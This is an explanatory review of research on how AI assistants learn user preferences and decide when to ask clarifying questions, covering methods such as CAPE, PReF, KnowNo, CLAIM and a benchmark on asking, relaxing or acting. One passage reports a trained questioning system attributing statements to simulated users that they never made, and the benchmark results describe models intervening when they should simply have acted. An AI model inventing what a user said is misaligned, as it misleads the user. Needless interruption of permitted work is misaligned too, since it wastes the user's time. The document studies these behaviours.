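The researchers tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems, with 50 simulated users per problem. A language model played each user from a written profile with strong views on only two to four of the possible preferences. It answered briefly, volunteered nothing and said it had no strong preference about anything outside the profile. After five questions, CAPE passed its completed profile to GPT-4.1, which wrote the response and also judged how well it suited the user. In the table,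 0% is the score of a response written without information about the user, and 100% is the score of one written with the user's true profile.

| Method | Questions | Medical | Mathematical | Social | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model to ask | 5 | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| Average preferences of other users | 0 | 73% | 74% | 82% | 72% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 71% | 76% | 71% | 55% |
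| CAPE | 5 | 77% | 80% | 87% | 78% |

CAPE averaged 80.8%, compared with 68.5% for reinforcement learning. To match CAPE, the reinforcement learning system needed about 2.5 times as many questions on the mathematical problems and seven times as many on the medical ones. On the other two sets, it still did worse after 15 questions than CAPE did after one.

One reason is that reinforcement learning learns little from each conversation. With 20 possible preferences and five questions, there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of questions, and the system has to work out which questions helped from a single score at the end of each conversation. CAPE learns from complete profiles, which give the correct value of each preference. The reinforcement learning system mostly settled on a fixed list of questions. On the mathematical problems, it asked every user the same ones, whatever they answered.

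However, the table also shows that most of the benefit comes from knowing what people in general want. Using other users' average preferences, without asking any questions, scores 75.5% on average, which is better than reinforcement learning. CAPE's five questions add only about five points. The choice of questions matters even less, since five well-chosen questions did about as well as six random ones. When the researchers removed the correlations between preferences, extra questions barely improved on the population average, so the gain comes mainly from what CAPE infers about a user's other preferences from each answer.

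Real people would also be less consistent than these simulated users, and simulated users can hide a system's mistakes. In a variant of the experiment with more talkative users, the reinforcement learning system began its questions with "You mentioned", followed by things the user had never said. The language model playing the user didn't object, though a real person probably would have.

### Starting without data about other people

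A new service has no complete profiles to learn from. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) instead get the starting belief by asking a language model to estimate a user's trade-offs in familiar units, such as how many Swiss francs a commuter would pay to save an hour. If the model's estimate is 30 francs, a minute is worth half a franc, so an extra minute should lower the utility of a trip by half as much as an extra franc. The system makes this estimate the centre of a bell-shaped prior, then updates the prior with the user's choices, using the logistic response model described earlier.

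This test used real people's choices from seven existing datasets. Six were surveys about hypothetical options, and one recorded actual trips in London. Arcanjo and colleagues set aside 100 people from each dataset and measured how often the system predicted their choices. The table shows the accuracy before the system received any of a person's choices, and how the language model's lead over an uninformed prior changed as it received more. Both informed priors also used facts about the person, such as age and income.

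| Choice | Uninformed prior | Language model's prior | Prior from other people's choices | Language model's lead later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 26% | 63% | 70% | 2–4 points |
| London trips | 22% | 62% | 78% | Gone after one choice |
| Cars, United States | 34% | 52% | 64% | 2–4 points |
| Cars, China | 36% | 44% | 50% | 1–3 points |
| Petrol or electric car | 49% | 54% | 66% | Gone after one choice |
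| Beer | 35% | 48% | 54% | Gone after one choice |
| Credit cards | 51% | 63% | 75% | 2–4 points |

The language model's prior had a large lead over the uninformed prior at first, but the lead was mostly short-lived. On the two travel datasets, it also somewhat overstates the benefit, because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing. The advantage lasted longer in log-loss, a measure that penalises confident wrong predictions. After one choice on the London, electric car and beer datasets, the language model's prior no longer picked the right option more often, but it still gave better probabilities.

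Arcanjo and colleagues also worked out how many real people a company would have to survey to get a prior as good as the language model's. They would need between about six and forty people when the prior is judged by log-loss, depending on the dataset. When it is judged by accuracy, they would need about six at most, except for beer, which would take about 65. A language model is therefore a sensible way to serve the first few customers, but a small survey soon does better.

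### From a profile to different behaviour

The simplest way to apply a profile is to put it in the instructions to a language model, as CAPE does. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it relies on the model to weigh the preferences sensibly when they conflict. Another approach is to use the profile to score possible responses, much as the system scored flights.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, do this with a method called PReF. They assume that everyone's reward function is a weighted sum of the same few base functions. If x is the request and y a response, the user's reward is

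r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_Jφ_J(x, y).

The base functions φ are the same for everybody, and only the weights λ differ. Suppose the two base functions measure brevity and formality, and a user has weights of 1 and −0.5. Response A scores 2 for brevity and 1 for formality, so its reward is 1.5. Response B scores 0.5 and 0, so its reward is 0.5. Under the logistic model, she should prefer A about 73% of the time. A few comparisons can be enough to estimate two weights, whereas learning a separate reward function for one user from scratch took over 500 comparisons in one of the paper's tests.

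PReF describes each user's preferences with a set of weights, which resemble the part-worths of conjoint analysis, except that nobody has to list the features. It starts with a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, where each cell records which response that user preferred. It looks for a small number of patterns that can be combined to reproduce the whole table, and trains a neural network to recognise them in new text. For a new user, it keeps the network fixed and asks for the comparisons that would best narrow down her weights. In one test, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

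Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers. Each saw 30 requests with two responses and picked the better one, or neither. The system estimated each volunteer's weights from the first 15 comparisons. The other 15 compared GPT-4o's ordinary answer with a version revised to suit those weights. The researchers couldn't retrain GPT-4o, so they had it produce many revisions in different styles and used the weights to choose one. The personalised version won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

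This is good evidence that a few choices can noticeably improve the responses a person gets. It is limited evidence about people in general, because the volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. The base functions also came from 84 simulated users, each defined by two traits such as "concise" and "humorous". The personalised response was always a revision of the ordinary one, so the extra round of writing may explain some of its advantage. Comparing it with revisions chosen for someone else would have settled this.

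A third way to apply preferences is to change what happens inside the language model while it writes. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Watson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Choice Vectors*, record the activations for texts that a user likes and texts that she dislikes. The difference between the averages is a vector that points from the disliked style towards the liked one:

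v = average activations for liked texts − average activations for disliked texts.

When the model later writes for this user, the system adds a multiple of v to the activations in the same layer. The model's weights don't change, and adding as many as three such vectors slowed it by less than 3%.

In the full workflow, the user makes about ten choices, each between two statements. One pair might be keeping communication casual or keeping a professional distance, and each choice would shift the model a little along that dimension. Watson and colleagues adopted this format after two longer versions failed. The first was a conventional survey, which few people completed. Users found it demanding and disliked giving sensitive information for no clear purpose. The second was a chat, and about 20% of users dropped out after a few exchanges. With pairs of statements, each choice took less than ten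 seconds, and the researchers report that the dropout rate fell by more than half. But they also changed other things, including the subject of the questions, so the improvement may not be due to the format alone.

In the pilot, 20 people answered the binary questions, most of them within three minutes. In a test of the vectors, 70–85% of participants thought the vectors brought the style closer to what they wanted. But those vectors came from a few example texts that participants had labelled as appealing or unappealing, not from their answers to the binary questions. The pilot therefore tested the questions and the vectors separately, and did not show that ten quick choices can produce a useful vector. It used GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, which were already old in 2025, and the changes were to style and tone.

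A profile can also be a set of written rules. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that first looks at examples of the decisions it will face and asks about whatever the user hasn't yet settled. It then writes a numbered list of rules, such as "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch; morning is fine." A language model reads the list before each decision. CLIPR's questions are open-ended, but a system could write the same kind of rules from answers to multiple-choice questions.

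Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with two other methods in a study of 30 people, aged 18 to 30, using requests to a kitchen assistant. One of them, GATE, also asks open-ended questions but keeps the whole conversation instead of turning it into rules. On requests similar to the examples, CLIPR chose the preferred action 84% of the time and GATE 70%. On less familiar requests, some of which had nothing to do with kitchens, the scores were 87% and 85%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Writing rules therefore seems to help a model apply a user's answers, at least in familiar situations. In separate tests with simulated users, rules written by one language model often worked with another, which isn't possible with activation vectors because different models have different activations.

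### Seeing and correcting the profile

Users could spot mistakes much more easily in some of these forms of profile than in others. If the traveller reads "Prefers short connections" in a list of rules, she can see at once that it is wrong. In the kitchen study, 96.7% of participants agreed that CLIPR's rules accurately represented their preferences. But checking the rules on a list is easier than noticing that one is missing, as some participants in the OPEN study discovered when they saw the test articles.

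CLIPR can also correct itself. It tracks how often the user accepts its decisions, and when the recent acceptance rate is unusually low compared with its past rate, it can ask her a clarifying question and propose new rules. It adopts them only if they would have done at least as well as the current ones on past decisions. To test this safeguard, Hyk and Saisubramanian had a simulated user give deliberately misleading answers, and CLIPR rejected 25 of the 33 resulting revisions.

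The trigger can miss users whom CLIPR has misunderstood from the start. After the first check, it responds to a drop in accuracy, so a steady error rate of about a third may never prompt a clarifying question. The method also assumes that the user reviews every decision and that her preferences stay the same.

PReF's weights are harder to interpret because the base functions have no names. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 examine responses with very high and very low scores and suggest labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal". Sliders could use labels like these, but the labels are a language model's guesses, and volunteers in the trial could influence their weights only by comparing responses.

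Users can't interpret a vector of activations on its own, so Watson and colleagues paired the vectors with a graph of labelled preferences. A user could record there, for instance, that she values honesty over politeness in direct messages. A few advanced users tried the graph and liked seeing how the system weighed their preferences, but it took too much time for casual use. Other users could correct the style by asking for a new version that was, say, more formal or more concise. Repeated corrections can add up and give blunt answers to someone who wanted slightly more direct ones, so the researchers limit the size of each change and let small changes fade over time. In their own review of ways to store preferences, they also concluded that plain text descriptions were the most reliable for language models, which favours an approach closer to CLIPR's rules.

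CAPE produces a readable list, but a mistake in it may be hard to trace. The instructions to GPT-4.1 describe the whole profile as information gathered in a conversation with the user. GPT-4.1 therefore cannot tell which preferences the user stated and which CAPE inferred, so it has no reason to be more careful with the inferred ones.

### When the user is unlike the others

That matters most for people unlike those the system learned from. Suppose five of the airline's 100 earlier travellers use wheelchairs. They avoid night flights because fewer assistance staff are on duty, and they want long layovers because they leave the plane last and need time to reach the next gate. All five are among the eight travellers who avoid night flights but don't dislike long layovers.

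Another wheelchair user tells the system that she avoids night flights, a common answer that she gives for an uncommon reason. The system raises the probability that she dislikes long layovers from 50% to 80% and looks for a short connection, which she may miss. Although her answer was honest and the arithmetic was correct, the system's estimate of what she wants is less accurate than it was before the question.

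The average result still looks good. Without the question about night flights, the system could correctly guess the layover preference of 50 of the 100 travellers. With it, the system could guess 74. But for the five wheelchair users, the guess goes from having an even chance of being right to being wrong every time. The system also becomes less likely to discover its mistake, because its uncertainty about layovers has fallen from 1 bit to 0.72, so asking about them directly would now provide less information on average.

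Published results are mostly averages, so they show little about how often this happens. The data used for CAPE also leaves out preferences that fewer than three users held, because there were too few examples to learn from. This is statistically reasonable, but it removes the cases in which filling in is most likely to fail. A second version of CAPE sorts people into types, which could in principle give wheelchair users their own type. It did worse overall than the linear formulas, so a developer who looks only at average scores would not choose it.

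Some of Shenfeld and colleagues' volunteers preferred the personalised response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The researchers suggest that the base functions covered too few attributes to include what the second group cared about. If so, more comparisons would not help.

Starting from a language model's guess carries risks for unusual users. Arcanjo and colleagues asked the model for a plausible range for each trade-off, and they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the system could learn from people's choices at a reasonable speed. In a simple statistical model with bell-shaped uncertainty, a range that is 16 times too narrow gives the initial guess 256 times the weight it should have. A typical user might not notice, but someone whose preferences are far from the guess would have to contradict it repeatedly. They avoided this by ignoring the language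 model's ranges and using the same wide range for everybody.

Giving the model personal details about the user, such as age, income and travel habits, doesn't reliably improve its first predictions either. The details made those predictions clearly better for Swiss travel, London trips and beer. They made them slightly less accurate on the other four datasets, though the difference was statistically significant only for credit cards. A model given someone's age and income may replace a general stereotype with a narrower one.

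*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* recommends that systems tell users when a response relies on inferred preferences and let them correct the inferences. Before booking, the system could show the traveller a single line that she could reject in a few seconds: "I've assumed that you'd like a short connection. Is that right?" But checking every inference this way would take as many questions as the system was trying to save, so it should prioritize those where a mistake would be serious, such as a connection she can't make.

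## How a system decides whether to ask or act

Decision theory offers a simple rule for when to check with the traveller and when to act. The system should ask its best question q only if the expected value of information (EVOI) exceeds the cost of asking:

EVOI(q) > c,

where c is the cost of interrupting her, in the same units as utility. Otherwise it should act on what it already believes.

### How the stakes change the decision

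Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the traveller wants to leave on Friday, with a 10% chance that she means Saturday. If asked, she would certainly answer correctly, but answering would take attention worth $5 to her. If a ticket for the wrong day costs her L dollars, booking now has an expected loss of 0.1 × L dollars. Asking removes that loss, so it is worth doing if L is more than 50.

| Ticket | Cost of the wrong day | Value of asking | Better choice | Confidence needed to book without asking |
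|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to change, with some hassle | $20 | $2 | Book | 75% |
| Changeable for a fee | $150 | $15 | Ask | 96.7% |
| Nonrefundable | $900 | $90 | Ask | 99.4% |

The last column shows why a fixed confidence threshold works badly. A system that books whenever it is at least 95% confident would ask needless questions about the first ticket and take too many risks with the third.

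A mistake she can undo is cheap only if she notices it in time. Suppose she can change the first ticket within 24 hours, but has a one-in-five chance of not checking the date until after that and losing the full $900. The average cost of the wrong day then rises from $20 to $196. This makes the question worth $19.60, so the assistant should ask after all.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on language-model agents in two guessing games with different stakes. Naming the right animal earned 1 point, diagnosing a patient correctly earned 10, and each question deducted 0.05 points. In one medical game, an agent that stopped at 90% confidence would have finished after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The estimated value of another question was still 0.70 points, so the agent following the rule asked four more and changed its diagnosis to constipation. In one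 animal game, the agent following the rule stopped after eight questions, at only 55% confidence, and correctly answered alpaca. Reaching 90% confidence took 17 questions and led to the same answer.

In their flight task, the agent saw five of a person's earlier choices and had to predict the next one. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the rule earned an average reward of 0.36 from about 1.5 questions, the same reward as always asking four questions. It did less well with higher penalties. In the guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule could not do worse on average than never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

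### When the user can correct a mistake

Sometimes the system can learn as much by acting as by asking. If the assistant shows the traveller a draft itinerary and she replies "Saturday, not Friday", it learns what it would have learned by asking her which day she wanted, and she has to correct the draft only if it is wrong.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes a method called REVOIR. A language model proposes several things the user might mean, and REVOIR simulates two courses of action for each. The assistant either asks a question and acts on the answer, or acts at once and, where the user can respond, tries again after a correction. REVOIR subtracts a penalty for every message from the value of each course and asks only if asking first has the higher value.

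The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. In one version the assistant's answer ended the conversation, and in the other the user could correct it. With a small Llama model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Every other method asked more questions in that version.

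In a second test, a household assistant had to cook meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied about half the preferences, almost the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked only an eleventh as many questions. With examples, it satisfied 56–59%, compared with 44% for a model that the test's developers had trained to ask questions. But REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it would miss the visa and hotel problem described earlier, where neither answer is useful without the other.

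### What an interruption costs

The rule needs a value for c, and nobody has a good way to measure it. Dong and colleagues use the same value for every question, which they call a first approximation. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) starts with the number of questions and adds two penalties, one for questions that are hard to read and one for questions the agent could have avoided. A language model rates each question's value, and the second penalty is 1 − value/10, so a question rated 3 out of 10 gets a penalty of 0.7.

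Timing also affects how disruptive and how useful a question is. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research on office work and computer use, which found that the harm from an interruption depends on when it happens and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. A question about the travel date, for example, is much more useful before the assistant has paid for the hotel than afterwards.

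### KnowNo

The cost-benefit rule requires reliable probabilities and a utility for every outcome. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for robots, called KnowNo, that needs neither. The developer chooses an acceptable failure rate, and the method works out when the robot must ask for help to keep failures within that rate.

In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model receives a text description of the scene and writes four candidate actions, labelled A to D. The system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The language model then answers its own multiple-choice question, and the system records the probability it gives to each letter. The system compares letters because they are all the same length, and comparing the probabilities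 of whole sentences would favour short ones.

These probabilities may be badly wrong, so KnowNo adjusts for them with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one. It starts with a calibration set of past cases in which somebody has recorded the correct action. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action, so a high score means that the model did badly. For N cases and an error allowance ε, the system sorts the scores from smallest to largest and finds the one in position

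(N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

If this score is q, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, the robot asks the person to choose among them.

Suppose a flight assistant uses the same method with 19 past requests and a 10% error allowance. Since 20 × 0.9 = 18, it takes the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.72, the assistant keeps every option with a probability of at least 28%. The traveller now asks for a Friday flight, and the model gives these probabilities:

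| Option | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 am, nonstop | 55% | Yes |
| 9 am, one stop | 30% | Yes |
| 11 am, nonstop | 8% | No |
| 6 pm, nonstop | 4% | No |
| An option not listed here | 3% | No |

The assistant asks her to choose between the first two. If the model had given the 7 am flight 85%, no other option could have reached 28%, and the assistant would have booked it without asking.

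The 18th score is the right one because, if the new request comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The assistant drops the correct option only if that score comes 19th or 20th, which happens 2 times in 20, or 10% of the time. This holds regardless of the language model's quality. A worse model produces higher calibration scores and therefore a lower threshold, so the assistant keeps more options and asks more often. A stricter allowance needs more calibration cases. With a 1% allowance, the formula gives a usable position only if there are at least 99.

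### What the guarantee covers

The 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected, and one particular set of 19 cases may be unrepresentative. By the standard formula for this variation, about one such set in ten would lead the system to include the correct option less than 81% of the time, and one in a hundred less than 70%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases, which took about an hour and a half to label for one-step tasks, and calibrated more strictly than their target. For a 15% failure rate, this means aiming for roughly 11%, so that the target holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

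For tasks with several steps, they give each past task the score of its worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. If they instead allowed a 10% chance of failure at each of five steps, the whole task could fail over 40% of the time.

The guarantee fails if new requests differ from the calibration cases, as they might if the airline calibrated its assistant on business travellers and then opened it to families. It also requires that the person always picks correctly, that the text description of the scene is accurate and that the robot can physically carry out its choice.

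Even when all these assumptions hold, the guarantee applies to requests as a whole, not to each kind of user. Suppose 5% of travellers use wheelchairs and the assistant gets all their bookings wrong. It can still meet a 90% target if it gets about 95% of the other bookings right. The fifth option may not help these travellers either, because the assistant shows it only if it also passes the threshold. In the example, it scored 3%, so the assistant left it out. A traveller who needs a step-free connection could stop the booking, but she could not choose "an option not listed here".

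KnowNo also counts every failure equally. Putting a metal bowl in a microwave may start a fire, while putting a drink in the wrong drawer is a minor annoyance, but each uses up the same share of the allowance. A developer can set a stricter allowance for dangerous tasks, but must then judge how bad different failures would be, which the method seemed to avoid. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of conformal prediction in general. They argue that it is unclear how a guarantee about including the right option relates to the decision maker's goals.

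### How often KnowNo asks

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots. They compared it with a simpler method that adds options, most probable first, until their combined probability passes a threshold. They tuned that threshold so that both methods had the same planning success.

| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Tasks with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food on a table | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
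| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets of 75% for sorting and 85% for the kitchen. In the kitchen, the robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly, because it also had to see and grasp things, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The help rates are high because the researchers made many instructions ambiguous on purpose, so the rates don't show how often such a robot would interrupt someone at home. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, KnowNo still planned correctly 87% of the time, but it would have asked for help in 86% of the kitchen tasks.

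Some of these questions may be unnecessary. If someone asks for a soda and would be happy with either a Coke or a Sprite, the robot may keep both options and ask which one to bring.

Later work tries to reduce the burden on the user. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into formal logic for robots, consults a second language model before it asks a person. If the first model leaves several options, the system keeps only those that are also in the second model's set, and it asks the user only if more than one remains. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planning model itself for use with conformal prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists work that separates ambiguous requests from difficult ones. That distinction matters for deciding whom to ask, because the traveller can say which day she wants to fly but can't necessarily help an assistant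 interpret the airline's baggage rules.

### Claude Code's question tool

Claude Code, a widely available coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, also has a tool called AskUserQuestion that lets the model ask the user multiple-choice questions during a task. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle approvals and user input* describes the fields of each question. The last column shows how a travel assistant might fill them in.

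| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| question | The full text of the question | "Which matters most for this trip?" |
| header | A label of up to 12 characters | "Priority" |
| options | Two to four choices, each with a label and a description | "Shorter journey": "Arrives the same evening, for about $300 more" |
| multiSelect | Whether the user may pick several options | No |

The model can send one to four questions at a time. Developers can add an "Other" choice that accepts typed text, and Claude Code already includes one. A newer version of the guide also describes how an application can pass on a general reply from a user who dismisses the questions. Anthropic then sends the model that reply instead of individual answers.

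By default, Claude Code pauses after asking a question until the user answers, but according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, users can set a limit of one, five or ten minutes. When the time runs out, the tool submits any options the user has already selected, with a note that the user may be away, and the model continues on its own judgement. Permission requests never time out in this way. This difference fits the cost-benefit rule, because a wrong guess about a report's format is easy to fix, but deleting the wrong files may be hard to undo.

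*Seeing like an agent*, an April 2026 blog post from Anthropic, explains how the company arrived at this design. Claude could already ask questions in plain text, but answering them seemed to take too long. The developers first let Claude include questions in the tool it used to present a finished plan. This confused Claude, because the user's answers might contradict the plan. The developers then told Claude to write its questions as a list with the options in brackets, which the software would turn into buttons. Claude usually managed this, but it sometimes added sentences, left out options or ignored the format. A separate tool solved both problems by requiring a fixed structure and stopping Claude before it went any further.

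The post gives no measurements from users, such as how long they took to answer, how often they chose "Other", or whether the finished code suited them better. The model decides whether to ask. Anthropic prompts it to use the tool particularly in plan mode, where it studies the code and proposes changes before making any, but the documentation does not describe any calculation of whether an answer is worth the interruption.

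### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

A developer can also train a model to judge when to ask. This requires examples of requests that do and don't need a question, which are expensive to label by hand. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) generates the labels automatically from disagreement among language models. A request is probably clear if five models give much the same answer to it, and probably missing information if they give five different answers.

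Their system groups the five answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. When four models agree and one doesn't, the entropy is 0.50, using natural logarithms. The threshold is 0.45, so a single dissenting answer is enough to mark a request as unclear. Another model then judges whether the request is missing essential information. If the two signals conflict, a further model decides. They conflicted in 52% of the training cases, so disagreement among answers is far from sufficient on its own.

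The level of agreement between models can be a misleading guide to whether a system should ask. Five models may recommend five different coffee shops when any of them would be fine. All five may also recommend the same cheap flight because none of them accounted for the possibility that the traveller needs to avoid stairs.

To choose a question for an unclear request, the system writes three candidates and simulates an answer to each. It then has the five models respond again and keeps the question that most reduces their disagreement. Preparing one example can take up to 25 language model calls, but this happens only during training. The finished model, also called CLAIM, is a single 8-billion-parameter Llama that decides in one step.

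The table shows how often CLAIM correctly judged whether a request needed a clarifying question. ClariLM, an earlier system, was trained on about 120,000 examples, compared with about 10,000 for CLAIM.

| Test set | Requests that need a question | Llama before training | ClariLM | CLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 62% | 61% | 81% | 82% |
| IN3 | 88% | 79% | 90% | 87% |
| CLAMBER | 50% | 55% | 64% | 65% |

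CLAIM matches the earlier system with far less data. But on IN3, a system that asked about every request would score 88%, slightly more than CLAIM. CLAMBER is a better test because half of its requests are clear. CLAIM is wrong about one in three CLAMBER requests. In most comparisons with other models, experts and ordinary users preferred CLAIM's responses more often than not, although they judged many more ties when the other model was large.

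Using several models seems important, because a model that makes an unwarranted assumption will often make the same one every time. When Yang and colleagues sampled one model repeatedly, its answers disagreed on only 34% of the IN3 requests, compared with 73% for the five different models.

### Ask, relax or act

The earlier question about night flights had no value because neither answer would have changed the booking. A question about preferences is also useless if no flight meets the traveller's requirements. If no flight costs less than $500 and arrives before noon, the assistant should suggest the smallest change to her requirements that would make a booking possible, such as raising the price limit to $540.

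Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act*, turned these distinctions into a benchmark. For each set of preferences p that the user might have, let Γ(p) be the set of acceptable actions. The model should

- act if at least one action belongs to Γ(p) for every possible p,
- ask if each Γ(p) contains some action but no action belongs to all of them,
- relax a requirement if no action satisfies the requirements at all.

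The tasks involve choosing apartments, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching two groups according to their preferences. They come in pairs that look alike, but the model should act in one and ask or relax in the other. A program computes the correct decision, so scoring doesn't rely on another language model.

On 4,320 tasks, GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time, but it got both tasks in a pair right only 85.6% of the time. In 303 of its 321 errors, it intervened when it should have just acted. The same was true of 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors.

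In the REVOIR experiments, by contrast, ordinary language-model agents asked very few questions. GPT-5.4 mini asked even fewer when it had more time to reason, apparently because it spent that time improving its answer. One likely explanation for the difference is that Li and colleagues tell the model which preference is missing and offer asking as one of the possible responses, while people usually don't point out the ambiguity in their own requests. If so, models may ask too many questions when they are told what is missing and too few when they have to notice it themselves.

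Instructions about how to answer also changed the models' decisions. Li and colleagues gave three models the same 2,160 tasks with three sets of instructions. The first set was the original, the second specified exactly what each kind of answer must contain, and the third also required evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference.

| Model | Original instructions | Exact contents specified | Evidence also required |
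|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.7% | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

Listing the best action under each possible preference helped, perhaps because deciding whether to ask consists mostly of making that list. Reminding the models that they could ask or relax made little difference. Letting them select from four finished answers helped GPT-6 Astra and Gemini, but Claude's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.4% and its unnecessary interventions nearly doubled.

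With the original instructions, many responses also made the right decision but had unusable contents. Only 51% of GPT-6 Astra's responses passed every check, compared with 94% once the instructions specified the contents. The benchmark caused part of this gap, because its original wording didn't always make clear where the model should put the resulting action.

The benchmark leaves out the cost of asking. Suppose the traveller's answer would determine which of two flights is better for her, but only by $2. The benchmark counts the question as necessary because neither flight is best under both answers. If interrupting her costs $5, the assistant should book either flight without asking.

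## Whether choosing works better than writing instructions

If the traveller could easily type what she wants, an assistant would have little reason to interrupt her with questions. Several experiments have compared the two approaches with real people. In most of them, each person conveys their preferences in some form, an AI uses this to predict decisions it hasn't seen, and the researchers count how often its predictions are right.

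### Choices against prompts

The most direct comparison is an experiment by Ellis and Huang, who asked American adults to choose between two lotteries 13 times. A typical question offered $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. Each person then wrote a prompt telling an AI how to choose lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute on it and could look back at their 13 choices. Finally, they made 13 new, similar choices.

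Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict people's new choices, one from their earlier choices and the other from the prompt they had written. People had a reason to write the prompt carefully, because an AI's picks might determine their bonus. They didn't know that their new choices would be used to score the AIs, so they had no reason to make those choices match the prompt.

In the September 2026 version of the paper, with 267 people, the AI that saw the choices predicted correctly 74% of the time, and the AI that saw the prompt 71%. In an April version with 147 people, the figures were 75% and 71%. Guessing would score 50%. The advantage is small, but two choices were enough to match a whole prompt. Two choices between two options each convey at most two bits, so much of the accuracy must come from what Claude already knows about how people choose.

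The prompts might have done worse because Claude is bad at applying written instructions, or because people are bad at writing them. To find out, Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt for each person from that person's 13 choices, under the same instructions that people had received. A fresh copy of Claude then used it to make predictions. These are the results for the 147 people in the April version:

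| Basis for the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| The person's prompt and 13 choices | 72% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 74% |
| The 13 choices | 75% |
| A standard economic formula fitted to the 13 choices | 76% |

The prompts Claude wrote did significantly better than the ones people wrote themselves, and about as well as the choices. A page of text can therefore hold the necessary information in a form Claude can use, and the difficulty is mostly in writing that page.

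Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4. Choices still worked better than written instructions, but by a smaller margin. The prompts that GPT-5.4 wrote were no better than people's, but it made better predictions from Claude's prompts than from people's. So some models are also poor at describing a person's preferences from examples.

### Who gained from choosing

The people who gained most were those whose choices didn't follow a simple rule. Some of the questions tested for this. Suppose someone prefers $3 for certain to an 80% chance of $4. If we set the utility of winning nothing at zero, expected utility theory implies that

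u($3) > 0.8 · u($4).

Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 · u($3) > 0.2 · u($4), so the same person should also prefer a 25% chance of $3 to a 20% chance of $4. Many people switch to the $4 in the second question, perhaps because the $3 was certain in the first. Similarly, a traveller might pay a lot to remove a 5% risk of missing her connection, but very little to reduce a 50% risk to 45%.

Prompts and choices worked equally well for the quarter or so of the 147 people who showed none of these reversals. Each additional reversal, out of a possible four, was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.4 percentage points for the prompt and 2.2 for the choices. One likely reason is that people can easily write "I prefer safe bets" but have trouble noticing their own exceptions, which the list of choices includes whether or not they notice them.

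About a quarter of people in the study got better predictions from their prompt than from their choices. Some of them may be good at describing themselves, since people whose prompts fitted their first 13 choices well also tended to get better predictions for the next 13 (a correlation of 0.47). But luck could explain most of this group. In the April data, the AI given the prompt and the AI given the choices disagreed on a quarter of the questions, or about three per person. Each question had only two answers, so one AI was right whenever they disagreed, and the four-point gap in accuracy implies that the AI with the choices was right in about 58% of these cases. If that rate were the same for everyone, the prompt would still give better predictions by chance for roughly 28% of people.

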